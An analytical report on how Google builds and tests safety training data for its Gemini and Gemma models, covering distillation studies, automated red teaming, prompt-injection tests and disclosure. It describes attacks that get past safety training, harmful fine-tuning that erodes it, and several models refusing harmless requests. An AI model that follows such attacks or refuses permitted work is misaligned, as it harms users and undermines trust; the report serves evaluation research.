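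Adding harmful requests and a teacher model's responses to the training data can make a model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They trained three open models on these responses and tested the models on a separate multilingual set. The smallest Gemma 2 model's rate of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6%, although o1-mini's rate was only 3.1%. The increases for a Llama model and a Qwen model were much smaller, and the Llama increase was not statistically significant.

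The researchers suspected that the cause was the teacher's more nuanced answers, which discussed a sensitive subject without giving harmful help. A model sorted the responses, placing 33.1% in this group and classing 57.2% as simple refusals. When the models were trained on the simple refusals alone, Gemma's rate was 12.0%, still above its original level. The Llama model's rate fell from its original 12.5% to 5.9%, and the Qwen model's from 5.7% to 4.0%.

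That solution would have a drawback for Google, whose policies call for the most helpful answer that is still safe. Many of the nuanced responses were attempts to give such an answer, and a student trained only on simple refusals might decline the cleaning question. Zhang and colleagues tested the models for unsafe answers and on school mathematics, where all three became worse, so their results don't show how much over-refusal the simpler data caused.

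Their method also differs from Google's in ways that could matter. They further trained finished chat models on text from another company's model, without matching that model's probabilities or adding reinforcement learning. The result is a reason to test a student model's safety after distillation, but it isn't evidence that Google's distillation made Gemma less safe.

A student model can learn safety behaviour from its teacher without becoming equally cautious. *SafeSteer* (2026) altered a teacher's internal activity so that it refused almost everything, including nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, then used on-policy distillation to pass its safety behaviour to a student. The student did not start refusing the harmless instructions.

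The largest teacher is not always the safest choice. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) compared students that had learned from different models' reasoning about safety, and found that the safety gap between teacher and student was not directly proportional to the teacher's size or capability. But students of very small teachers lost more general ability. One 14-billion-parameter student lost 48% to 57% of its measured usefulness after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

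Safety behaviour that survives distillation may still be lost in later fine-tuning. This matters especially for Gemma because its weights are public, so anyone can fine-tune them. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Native Safety Travel?* with a teacher whose developers had built safety into its pre-training data. They distilled its behaviour into an ordinary model of the same size, then fine-tuned that student on school mathematics. The figures below are average compliance rates across four sets of harmful requests.

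| How the student learned safety | Before mathematics training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training, no teacher | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Off-policy, teacher with safety in pre-training | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| On-policy, teacher with ordinary safety training | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| On-policy, teacher with safety in pre-training | 0.2% | 5.2% |

All four students looked safe at first, but only the one trained with on-policy distillation from the special teacher stayed safe. Shang and colleagues conclude that lasting safety required both. Their off-policy version also used the forward divergence and their on-policy version the reverse, which could explain part of the difference between those two students.

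Gemma 2 learned partly by on-policy distillation, but that alone doesn't make it comparable to the most durable student in this study. Google filters unsafe material from its pre-training data. The study's teacher received more than that, because its developers had rewritten risky web pages as safer text, refusals and educational articles. If Gemma's teacher got most of its safety behaviour in post-training, the student that rose to 15.8% is the closer comparison.

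Even the most durable student had limited protection against deliberate misuse. When Shang and colleagues replaced 10% of the mathematics examples with harmful ones, this student complied with 51.0% of the requests in a separate test, compared with 57.4% for the student with ordinary safety training. When they replaced 20% or more, the two students performed about equally badly.

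## How the trained models are tested, and what the results show

Developers test a model's safety training by sending it difficult requests and counting the bad answers. Google often has models write these requests, as it does for training, and has models judge many of the answers. Synthetic data can therefore affect a safety score both by changing how the model behaves and by determining which of its mistakes the test can find.

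### Why test questions must stay out of training

A model can do well on questions it has trained on without learning anything that carries over to new ones. Suppose a team writes 1,000 harmful queries and its model answers 200 of them badly. The team writes better responses to those 200, trains the model on them and repeats the test. The model now fails on 20 of the queries, so its violation rate seems to have dropped from 20% to 2%. But on 1,000 new queries of the same kind, it fails on 120. The training cut failures by 90% on the original queries but by only 40% on new ones, so the team can't measure the broader improvement by repeating the original test.

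A test also becomes less reliable when a team uses it to make choices, even if the team never trains on it. If the team tries ten mixtures of training data and keeps the one with the best score, part of that score is probably luck.

Google runs development evaluations to find and fix weaknesses during training, and assurance evaluations to inform the decision to release the model. According to *Gemini* and *Gemini 2.5*, a group outside the development team runs the assurance evaluations, withholds the prompts from the developers and gives them only general findings. It might report, for example, that a model gives poor medical advice in one language.

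For Gemini 1.0, a "highly-capable language model" generated text prompts in 12 languages for both kinds of test, starting from seeds that human testers had collected and verified for each category. The team filtered and rewrote the prompts with human review, then split them into a development set and an assurance set.

The two sets had the same origin, so they probably have the same gaps. If the generator produced prompts about bleach but none about pool chemicals, neither set would show that the model gives dangerous advice about pool chemicals. The assurance set can only show whether the model's progress on the development prompts carries over to similar prompts.

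Training queries could resemble the test prompts for the same reason. The team also used language models to write some of the training queries, and it did not say whether the same model wrote the test prompts. If one model wrote both, the test prompts would resemble the training queries even if none appeared in both sets. The human-verified seeds and the human review make this less likely.

### Who writes the tests and who judges the answers

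The Gemini 1.0 team relied more heavily on people for images and video than for text. Content moderators prepared the image tests, and human raters judged the answers. For video, the team worked with more than 1,000 Google employees from 39 countries and regions. For text, it judged the answers using both human annotators and automatic classifiers trained on earlier conversations with models.

The team described the results without giving violation rates. In the text tests, the overall violation rate fell over successive versions, and Pro and Ultra were about equally safe. Medical advice and harassment needed the most improvement. Image results improved notably after the team created dedicated training data. In the video tests, hate and dangerous content were the weakest areas, partly because the models made claims the video did not support.

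Google's specialist testers also found that early versions of the model would agree to some requests involving violence, self-harm or dangerous substances after simple attempts to get around their training. The team used this finding to improve later versions. In a separate exercise with a version of Ultra from December 2023, testers found problems across the policy areas even when they applied little pressure, and more when they applied a lot. This doesn't contradict Google's since-withdrawn claim that its recipe had fixed most text harms, because that claim concerned problems already identified in Pro, while the exercise showed that a new search could still find many problems.

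For Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Google used models to write a large number of adversarial queries and human raters to label whether each answer violated the policies. Human labelling avoids the risk that a model acting as judge will approve mistakes it shares with the model that wrote the training data, but it can't reveal failures on queries that the models didn't generate. Google described Gemma 3's violation rate as low overall but did not publish it.

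Most of these tests measure the model's own behaviour, without the safety filters that Google adds to its products, so people who use Google's apps should encounter fewer violations than the tests found. For Gemma, the unfiltered result is more relevant, because anyone can run the model without filters.

### Automated red teaming for Gemini 2.5

A fixed list of prompts becomes less informative once a model handles most of them well. The Gemini 2.5 team therefore also used automated red teaming, which keeps searching for new failures. It involves three roles, all played by Gemini models:

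1. Attackers receive a goal, such as getting a response that violates a particular policy. They write ordinary-language queries and cannot see the inside of the model they are testing.
2. The target is the version of Gemini under test, which answers the queries.
3. Judges score the result, for instance against a set of policies. Some are prompted models and others have had extra training for the job.

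The attackers receive the judges' scores as a reward and adjust their later attempts to score higher. The team directs the search with policy guidelines, topics in the news and records of past incidents. Experts contribute some of the policies, and Gemini drafts others, which people review before use.

The attackers can look for unhelpful responses, a bad tone or a lack of neutrality as well as harmful answers. For example, one attacker might try to get instructions for making a toxic gas from cleaning products, while another looks for innocent questions about those products that the model refuses.

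The system finds thousands of informative examples an hour in each area, and the team uses them to build both test sets and training sets. It published these failure rates:

| | 1.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-content violations | 38.3% | 43.5% | 25.2% | 26.9% | 24.3% |
| Helpfulness violations | 9.5% | 8.9% | 8.1% | 6.6% | 6.1% |

The attackers were trying to cause failures, so the figures don't mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro gives dangerous answers to a quarter of its users. *Gemini 2.5* also doesn't specify whether the percentages are shares of queries, conversations or something else. The figures are more useful for comparing models. Both rates fell from 1.5 Pro to 2.5 Pro, the first by 44% and the second by 31%. Most of the improvement on dangerous content had come by 2.0 Flash, and 2.5 Flash did slightly worse than its predecessor.

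Google trains its models on failures that this system finds, so some of the improvement between generations may come from training for this test. This is less of a problem than it would be with a fixed list of attacks, because the attackers adapt and can move on to new weaknesses once the team has corrected the old ones.

The models may still all miss the same errors. Suppose Gemini wrongly treats two cleaning products as safe to mix. The target recommends mixing them, the judge does not flag the answer, and the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it. The search then moves on, and the measured failure rate stays low. Google also has human testers look for failures, and they are more likely to catch an error that all the models share.

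### What a 10% change means

Google reports most of its other results as changes from an earlier model. A change can be absolute or relative. If a model violates the policies on 20% of test prompts, an absolute fall of 10 percentage points lowers the rate to 10%, while a relative fall of 10% lowers it only to 18%.

*Gemini 2.5* doesn't specify which kind it uses for the following results. They come from automated tests on fixed sets of prompts. The report compares the Flash models with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 2.5 Pro with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Improvement means a minus sign for violations and a plus sign for helpfulness.

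| | 2.0 Flash-Lite | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, English text | −14.3% | −12.7% | −8.2% | −0.9% |
| Violations, other languages | −7.3% | −7.8% | +1.1% | −3.5% |
| Violations, questions with images | +4.6% | +5.2% | +6.4% | +1.8% |
| Helpfulness and instruction following | −19.7% | −13.2% | +13.6% | +14.8% |

The 2.0 models became safer on text and much less helpful, which fits Google's admission that the models refused too many harmless requests. The 2.5 models became more helpful than the 1.5 generation but kept only part of the safety gain in English. Tone improved in all four comparisons.

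This trade-off is expected after training a model to answer requests it used to refuse. Google acknowledges that the new models' greater willingness to engage can affect their automated safety scores. Its staff found that the flagged violations were concentrated in explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly in creative work such as historical fiction.

That concentration may explain why 2.5 Pro improved by only 0.9% here but did far better than 1.5 Pro in automated red teaming. The red-teaming figures cover only dangerous content, so they would not include extra violations in sexual or hateful fiction.

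The two tests also give conflicting results on helpfulness. On the fixed prompts, 2.0 Flash was 13.2% less helpful than 1.5 Flash, but in automated red teaming its helpfulness violations fell from 9.5% to 8.1%. Perhaps the fixed set contains more of the harmless requests that 2.0 Flash refused, while the attackers found other kinds of unhelpful answer. Google does not explain the difference, although it presents the red-teaming figures as evidence of steady progress. Those figures alone do not show the over-refusal that Google set out to correct in the next generation.

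All four models had more violations on image questions than the 1.5 generation, though Google reports no egregious ones. In the assurance evaluations, the 2.5 models had lower violation rates than earlier generations in most formats, but their rate for images was still relatively high.

The assurance group also tested for unsupported guesses about people in photographs, which a model should usually decline to make. The 2.0 and 2.5 models made fewer such guesses than the 1.5 models. However, they were more likely to guess about people with lighter skin than about people with darker skin, a difference that an average score would not show.

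### Results for the Gemini 3 series

For later models, Google specifies that the changes are absolute. Google DeepMind compares Gemini 3 Pro with 2.5 Pro and, in its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, 3 Flash with 2.5 Flash. All the figures come from automated tests.

| Change in percentage points | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Text safety | −10.4 | −3.1 |
| Safety in several languages | +0.2 | +0.1 |
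| Safety with images | +3.1 | −2.3 |
| Tone of refusals | +7.9 | +3.8 |
| Unjustified refusals | +3.7 | −10.4 |

Lower is better in the three safety rows. If the text score is the percentage of responses that violate the policies, Gemini 2.5 Pro must have violated them on at least 10.4% of the prompts, because the rate fell by 10.4 points from there and can't go below zero. Google doesn't publish the starting rate. The true rate in ordinary use would be much lower, since the prompts are deliberately difficult and automated tests raise false alarms.

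The refusal scores are harder to interpret. Google labels Gemini 3 Pro's 3.7-point rise "non-egregious", as it does the model's higher violation scores, so the rise probably means that Gemini 3 Pro refused slightly more acceptable requests than 2.5 Pro did. On the same reading, Gemini 3 Flash refused far fewer than 2.5 Flash and was also safer on text and images, so safety and helpfulness can apparently improve together.

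Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* reports that the model's text violations were 8.14 points lower than those of 3.1 Flash-Lite, but that its unjustified refusals rose slightly. Google says this is because the model is more likely to refuse on sensitive topics in order to remain safe. For the 2.5 generation, Google had treated that kind of caution as a fault to correct.

Other changes in text safety were mostly smaller. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* reports that the score fell by 1.18 points from 2.5 Flash-Lite to 3.1 Flash-Lite. The company's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* card reports a fall of 3.9 points from 3 Flash to 3.5 Flash, and its *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card reports a further fall of 1.35 points and a slightly worse tone. The most recent of these cards, *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, describes safety and tone as similar to those of 3.7 Flash, with a slight decline in safety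 outside English.

The changes for the Flash models can't be reliably added together, because Google keeps revising its prompts and its automated judges. Their sum, a fall of 8.35 points in violations between 2.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, would be valid only if every comparison used the same test. Google also warns that the Gemini 3 Pro results are not directly comparable with those on earlier cards.

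Very small changes may also be noise. Google DeepMind reports that the text safety score rose by 0.10 points from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro. On a test of 1,000 prompts, that would be one response. Models usually give somewhat different answers each time, so rerunning the test could change the score by more than that. The result tables don't include the number of prompts or a margin of error.

Google also had specialist teams test Gemini 3 Pro by hand. They found its content safety similar to or better than 2.5 Pro's and found no egregious concerns outside the strict policies. The two main remaining risks Google lists are techniques for getting around the model's safety training and a possible decline in its behaviour over long conversations. A test made up of single questions would not detect such a decline.

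### Results for Gemma

The team published more precise results for the first Gemma models, from a human comparison with margins of error. Raters compared Gemma 1.1's answers with those of Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, an open model from the French company Mistral, on about 400 prompts that tested "basic safety protocols".

| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
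| Gemma 1.1 7B | 51.5% | 23.9% | 24.6% | 63.5% | 60.7–66.1% |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 48.5% | 23.2% | 28.3% | 60.1% | 57.3–62.8% |

The win rate counts each tie as half a win, so the larger model's is 51.5 + 23.9/2, or about 63.5%. Both models did better than their Gemma 1.0 versions, which scored 58% and 56.5%.

The margins of error are narrower than 400 single judgements would give. The 7B model's interval would then extend about four points either way, but the published one extends 2.7. That would take about 900 judgements, so several people probably rated each prompt. If the team treated ratings of the same prompt as independent, the published interval is too narrow. Even with a four-point margin, both models would still be clearly ahead of Mistral's.

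A win rate ranks two models but doesn't measure how safe either one is. A model can also win on safety without being very capable. The 2B model beat its competitor on safety, but won only 45% of the time against the same competitor on a separate set of about 1,000 prompts that tested instruction following. Even a weak model can write a short refusal, which can be enough to win a safety comparison.

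*Gemma* also reports results on standard academic tests. The 7B model did better than Mistral's on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language about minority groups, with an average toxicity score of 38.75 compared with 61.77. It did worse on BBQ questions that don't contain enough information for an answer, which test whether a model relies on stereotypes, scoring 86.1% compared with 97.5%. These tests measure bias and offensive language, so they provide little evidence about the effects of training on harmful requests.

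The three Gemma 2 models had safety win rates between 55% and 57.8% against OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with 42.8% for Gemma 1.1 7B. The largest Gemma 2 model had the lowest rate of the three.

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, which covers the newest generation, makes the strongest safety claims of any of the reports and gives the least evidence for them. It describes "major improvements in every category of content safety" over earlier Gemma models, low rates of unjustified refusal and minimal policy violations for text and images at every model size. The team used both automated and human evaluations, without safety filters, but the report gives no rates, sample sizes or test prompts. The claims may well be true, though a reader can't tell whether the violation rate fell from 10% to 2% or from 2% to 1%, or how many acceptable requests the models refuse.

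Outside researchers have run public tests on some Gemma models. Before the researchers trained it further, the smallest Gemma 2 model failed on 16.0% of the harmful requests in the distillation study by Budathoki and colleagues and on 5.0% in the one by Zhang and colleagues. Both results are consistent with Google's account in that the model handled most harmful requests safely. But the first rate is about three times the second because the studies used different prompts and defined failure differently, so a description such as "low" or "minimal" is hard to interpret without knowing the test. Neither figure measures over-refusal, so they can't confirm that Gemma also avoids refusing harmless requests.

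### Whether synthetic data caused the improvements

The published safety results for Gemini 1.0, Gemini 2.5, the Gemini 3 series and Gemma don't include an ablation that measures the effect of synthetic safety data. For this test, a developer would train the same model with and without the data and keep everything else the same.

The Gemini 1.0 team compared models that had received its safety measures with models that had not. The comparison tested all the measures together, including human-written responses and reinforcement learning from human preferences, so it could show whether they worked as a whole but not how much of the improvement came from model-generated queries or revised responses.

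Comparisons between generations are even harder to interpret. Between Gemini 1.5 and 2.5, Google changed the architecture, improved the filtering of its pre-training data, used more computing power for reinforcement learning and added the ability to reason before answering. Any of these changes might affect how a model handles a harmful request.

Gemma 2 learned mostly from responses that a larger model had written, and its safety win rate was well above that of Gemma 1.1. This timing doesn't show that the synthetic responses caused the improvement, because Gemma 2 also had a much larger reward model and different pre-training, and Gemma 1 had used some synthetic data too. The figures don't rule out that the reward model caused the whole improvement.

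Google comes closest to crediting a particular kind of training when it reports on security. For Gemini 2.5, it tested whether instructions hidden in an email could make the model reveal private information. The test used 500 held-out scenarios, with Gemini-generated conversations that contained fictional private details. Three automated attack methods had success rates of 82% to 96% against Gemini 1.5 Flash and 4% to 54% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google attributes the improvement to adversarial training introduced with Gemini 2.5.

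The figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the generation in between, give this explanation some support. That model did not have the new training, and one of the methods succeeded against it 98.4% of the time, compared with 82.2% for 1.5 Flash, so progress in general ability had evidently not solved the problem. Still, 2.5 Flash differs from 2.0 Flash in many other ways, and the test concerns hidden instructions, not requests for harmful content.

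A proper ablation would need more than two versions of a model, because a model can learn the same behavior from human data as from synthetic data. The violation rates below are invented.

| Safety data used in training | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Human-written only | 11% |
| Synthetic only | 12% |
| Both | 8% |

In this example, synthetic data lowers the rate by 18 points on its own but by only 3 points when added to human-written data. Both comparisons are useful, because the first is relevant to a developer with no human data and the second to one deciding whether to add synthetic data to an existing collection.

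The test would also have to include harmless requests, to detect over-refusal. People should write at least some of the harmful queries. If a model wrote both the training and test queries, the test would resemble the synthetic data more closely than the human data, which would give the synthetic data an unfair advantage.

Such an experiment would be practical for Google, which would only have to repeat the post-training from the same pre-trained model. The Gemini 1.0 team tested different mixtures of safety data on smaller models, and it published a similar comparison for another kind of data. It trained a Gemini Pro chat model with and without image examples and found that the quality of text answers hardly differed (0.01 ± 0.01 on its preference scale). Google may have run the equivalent test for synthetic safety data without publishing it.

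## How much detail each report gives

Google gave its fullest account of how models write safety data in its first Gemini report. In 2025 it explained more about who or what grades the responses, then moved most of its Gemini documentation into short model cards that barely cover either subject. The Gemma reports have also become less specific, although they are still full technical reports. Some details appear only on a form that European law requires and in Google's answers to a questionnaire from Stanford University researchers.

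### Ten documents compared

The table scores ten documents on how much detail they give about the data used to train models to handle harmful requests. The columns cover how Google generated the queries, how it produced the responses, who or what rated them, what it filtered out, which model generated the data, how many examples there are, and whether the document includes one.

"Stated" means that the document answers the question, including the main steps if the question is about a method. "Partly" means that it names only a source or a technique, describes a model without naming it, or covers training data in general rather than safety data. Filtering counts as stated if the document lists what the team removed from its post-training data. A reference to another document does not count toward either rating. The table has no scores for Gemini 1.5 or Gemini 4 Argon.

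| Document | Queries | Responses | Raters | Filtering | Generator | Number | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0, first version | Stated | Stated | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gemini 1.0, revised | Stated | Stated | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not stated | Partly |
| Gemini 2.5 report (also covers 2.0) | Stated | Partly | Stated | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not stated |
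| Gemini 3 Pro card | Not stated | Not stated | Partly | Partly | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro card | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash card | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gemma 1 report | Partly | Partly | Stated | Stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
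| Gemma 2 report | Partly | Partly | Partly | Stated | Partly | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gemma 3 report | Not stated | Partly | Partly | Stated | Partly | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gemma 4 report | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

A report needs to give little detail to qualify as "stated". Gemini 1.0 qualifies for responses even though the team published neither its constitutions nor the number of revisions, which anyone outside Google would need to repeat the work.

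No document gives the number of safety examples or prints a training example. The closest figure to a count is the hourly rate at which automated red teaming found useful examples for Gemini 2.5. The revised Gemini 1.0 report is marked "partly" for printing examples because it includes the flat-Earth page, which is output from a finished chatbot, not training data.

The Gemini 2.5 report gives less detail than the Gemini 1.0 report about how responses were revised, but more about how they were graded. Detail then dropped sharply with Gemini 3. The Gemma reports lost detail gradually, until only the list of filtered material was left.

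### Gemini 2.0 and the late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Gemini 2.0 shares a row with 2.5 because *Gemini 2.5* covers 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, and Google did not publish a separate technical report for them. Both models also have model cards, last updated in April 2025 according to Google DeepMind's list, *Model cards*. A third model, 2.0 Pro, was released only as an experimental model.

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) compares this with three earlier commitments. In July 2023, Google agreed at the White House to publish reports on major new models, including their safety evaluations, limitations, effects on society and adversarial testing results. That October, it committed to a G7 code of conduct that calls for public reporting of what AI systems can and can't do. It made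 similar commitments in Seoul in May 2024.

On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told reporters that the company had tested the model before release and that a report and model cards were "forthcoming". Google did not answer when asked whether it had given the model to government testers in Britain or the United States.

The six-page card appeared about three weeks after the launch. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google denied its critics' charge that it had broken its commitments, and said it would publish a more complete safety report "once per model family". Google still called the model a preview at the time, although anyone could try it through the company's developer site and Google was offering it widely to American college students.

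Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" and suggested that the delay and missing results might mean Google hadn't finished its safety tests before releasing the model, or that it had adopted a policy of withholding results until the model was available to everyone. The second explanation fits Google's statements better, since the company maintained that it had done its testing before the release. It also fits the 9 May version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which promises the next technical report after the 2.5 series becomes generally available.

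Bankston also worried that one report per family would leave out the results for modified versions of a model, which can behave quite differently from the original. Google's later cards do include separate safety results for each new Gemini 3 model, but they leave out the description of training.

The May card is at least ten pages long, longer than the first version, and several pages cover tests of dangerous capabilities. It names over-refusal and a sometimes "preachy" tone as the model's main safety limitations. Its one sentence on post-training data lists instructions paired with responses, human preferences and examples of tool use. The card doesn't mention that models wrote any of this data.

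The card's results are hard to reconcile with those in the technical report. The card says the May preview broke the rules on text 8.6 percentage points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro, while the June report gives an improvement of 0.9% for 2.5 Pro on English text. Both figures may be right, since Google was revising both the model and its tests in this period, but a reader can't tell how much each revision contributed to the difference.

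Critics accused Google of breaking promises about capabilities, limitations and test results. As Nolan and Kahn describe them, none of these promises requires a company to explain how it made its training data, so Google could have published the card on time and still left out everything the table covers.

### What the Gemini 3 cards contain

Google DeepMind published the Gemini 3 Pro card in November 2025 and noted that it "includes more essential information" than previous cards. The company hoped that more information about training data, distribution and intended uses would help developers.

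For training data, the claim holds up against the 2.5 Pro card. The older card describes the types of content in the data but hardly mentions where Google got it. The new one names six sources:

- public datasets
- data that Google's crawlers collect from the web
- licensed data
- data from users of Google's products
- other data that Google acquires or produces in its business, or gets from its workforce
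- "AI-generated synthetic data"

The card gives no further detail on the last item, which could include harmful queries and revised responses, but also mathematics problems, computer code or artificial speech. A separate list of safety measures, identical to the one in the 2.5 Pro card, includes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback. The list does not include synthetic data, so Google does not tie any of this data to safety. Since the listed methods are the same, Google probably still used model-written safety data much as it did for Gemini 2.5, but this is an inference.

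The six sources correspond to the six main headings in a form that the European Union requires developers to fill in. The description of the fifth source also appears almost word for word in the forms that Google later completed. The European Commission published the blank form in July 2025, four months before the card, so Google may have mentioned synthetic data because the form has a heading for it. That would explain why the card lists synthetic data without stating its purpose, which the form doesn't require.

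The 2.5 Pro card summarises the results of Google's assurance evaluations, but the Gemini 3 Pro card has no such summary and doesn't list assurance evaluations among its types of test. Specialists from outside the development team still tested Gemini 3 Pro by hand. Google may have renamed or reorganised the assurance evaluations, or stopped describing them.

Later cards in the series mostly contain references to other documents instead of details. In the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind describes the training dataset in two sentences, stating that the model is based on Gemini 3 Pro and that more information is in that model's card. The entries on data processing and mitigations contain similar references.

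The chain of references is longer for the Flash models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the 3 Flash card for training data, which refers them to the Gemini 3 Pro card. Someone who starts with the 3.6 Flash card has to open three more documents to find the words "AI-generated synthetic data". For mitigations, the chain from the 3.5 Flash card goes through the 3.1 Pro card instead.

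These references save space when a new model inherits its training from an old one, but they can't describe anything Google has added since. Gemini 3 Pro has a knowledge cutoff of January 2025 and 3.6 Flash has one of March 2026, so Google must have trained 3.6 Flash on newer material that a card from November 2025 could not have covered. Google DeepMind also states that it trained 3.6 Flash "to minimize refusals for beneficial uses". This safety training presumably required new examples or new grading, but the 3.6 Flash card doesn't explain how Google did it.

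Small errors suggest that Google copies text from one card to the next. The reference in the 3 Flash card names the wrong model, Gemini 3 Pro Image. The results table in the 3.1 Pro card compares the model with Gemini 3 Pro, but a footnote still lists Gemini 2.5 Pro as the comparison model. So a missing or repeated phrase in these cards may be an editing accident.

One card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), does mention synthetic data as a safety measure. It covers a model that makes and edits videos. Under pre-training mitigations, Google says it used "diverse synthetic captioning" to help the model represent a wide variety of concepts accurately. These captions presumably describe the training material, so they have little in common with harmful queries or revised answers. But Google explains their purpose in one sentence, which shows that a card has room for this detail.

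### The documents for Gemini 4 Argon

Google released more material with Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 than with any of the Gemini 3 models described above, but most of it concerns severe risks. The contents list of the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* divides Google's mitigations into five groups: model training, safeguards that operate while the model is in use, monitoring and enforcement against abusive accounts, controls on what the AI itself can do, and special access for trusted users.

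The part on model training takes up about one page. The assessment of misuse, which covers weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, runs from page 21 to page 55. About eight more pages cover tests of the safeguards against misuse, and the assessment of loss of control runs from page 63 to the end of the report.

No chapter in this list is devoted to content safety for ordinary requests, the main subject of Google's earlier accounts of synthetic data. The safeguards chapter examines attempts to get around the model's protections, but only for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological harm. These tests are not designed for everyday questions, such as which cleaning products not to mix.

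In the accompanying post, Dragan and Popa explain one training decision, the choice not to penalise a model's written reasoning, though their example concerns shortcuts, not harmful requests. The Gemini 3 cards contain no comparable explanation.

### What Google told European regulators

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family, which includes 3 Flash, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash, is dated 2 July. Google's second summary with the same title (2026), for Gemma 4, followed on 31 July.

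In both, Google names the Gemini 3 family as a source of synthetic training data. It adds that it "may use" fine-tuned versions of internal models, as well as models that are not general-purpose. This wording leaves open whether Google used such models for Gemma 4 and what it had fine-tuned them to do.

For Gemma 4, this adds information missing from the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, which doesn't identify any model as a teacher or a generator. It also makes it more likely that Gemma 4's teacher was a Gemini model, but doesn't prove it, because a teacher can supply probabilities instead of finished text, and Google may not count those as synthetic data. It also doesn't show whether Gemini 3 models wrote any of Gemma's answers to harmful requests.

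Google gives no purpose or amount for the synthetic data in either summary, but the form doesn't ask for them. It asks whether the developer used such data, whether it was text, images, audio or video, and which models generated it. The form covers size only for the training data as a whole, and in very broad ranges. The middle range for text is 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Google could have explained the purpose in the optional comments box, but left it empty.

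The form reveals little about when Google made the data. Google gave January 2025, Gemma 4's knowledge cutoff, as the latest date on which it collected training data. Gemini 3 Pro has the same cutoff and came out in November 2025, so any data that Gemini 3 models wrote for Gemma 4 almost certainly dates from after January 2025. The date Google gave therefore indicates how recent the model's knowledge is, not when Google finished making its training data.

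The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries. In AIAL's *Gemma 4* (2026), Google's summary scored 59.54% for transparency and 53.6% for usefulness, a C for each. Most of the lost points were for general statements where the form calls for specifics. For example, instead of listing large public datasets, Google wrote that its datasets cover sectors such as education, government, law and research.

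The part on synthetic and other data scored 78.18% for transparency, compared with 6.92% for the part on public data. It received full marks for completeness and none for comprehensibility. The full marks for completeness are consistent with the form's narrow questions, all of which Google could answer without explaining what the synthetic data was for.

AIAL also notes that the Gemma 4 summary is nearly the same as the one for Gemini 3 Pro. The passages on synthetic data are identical, so the summaries don't show whether Google used such data differently for the two families.

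### Google's answers to the Stanford index

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models asks more direct questions in its Foundation Model Transparency Index. Each question is worth one point, with no partial credit. The *Google Transparency Report* from the index's December 2025 edition records Google's answers and scores. Google earned points on five of the 20 questions about data, including both questions about synthetic data. The answers are based on the documents for the Gemini 2.5 generation.

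| Question | Google's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Which models generated the synthetic data? | Models in the Gemini 1.5 and 2.X families | 1 |
| What was it for? | Adversarial prompts, revised responses, and responses for training the reward model | 1 |
| Where did new human-written data come from? | Withheld for safety and security reasons | 0 |
| What instructions did the people who made it get? | General principles for treating such workers, but no instructions | 0 |
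| How much data was there in total? | "We do not disclose this." | 0 |

The first answer gives more detail on this subject than any of the ten documents compared above. Google says it used both earlier and current models to generate synthetic data for training and evaluation. One generation of Gemini may therefore have helped train and test the next, although Google doesn't specify in the answer which model did which job.

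The second answer largely repeats the Gemini 2.5 report, but it clarifies that Google calls the prompts from "model-model interactions" synthetic.

That answer earned a full point because Stanford asked what the data was for, and Google explained its purpose. The Gemini 2.5 report gets only "partly" for its very similar passage on responses because the table rates reports on whether they explain how Google produced the responses, and a reference to "custom data generation recipes" doesn't explain that.

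Google did much worse on the other 18 data questions, scoring three points. Some of its answers fell just short because they were not definite enough. When asked how it acquires data, Google replied that it uses "most of these industry methods" and gave examples. Stanford CRFM gave this answer no point, partly because the words "for example" left it unclear whether the list was complete.

### Why the detail may have changed

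In its answers to Stanford, Google says it does not name its public datasets or its sources of human-written data because detailed reporting on training data could help attackers. It argues that such reporting can make it easier to poison the data, which means planting material that teaches a model something harmful. It says the reporting could also help people reconstruct private data.

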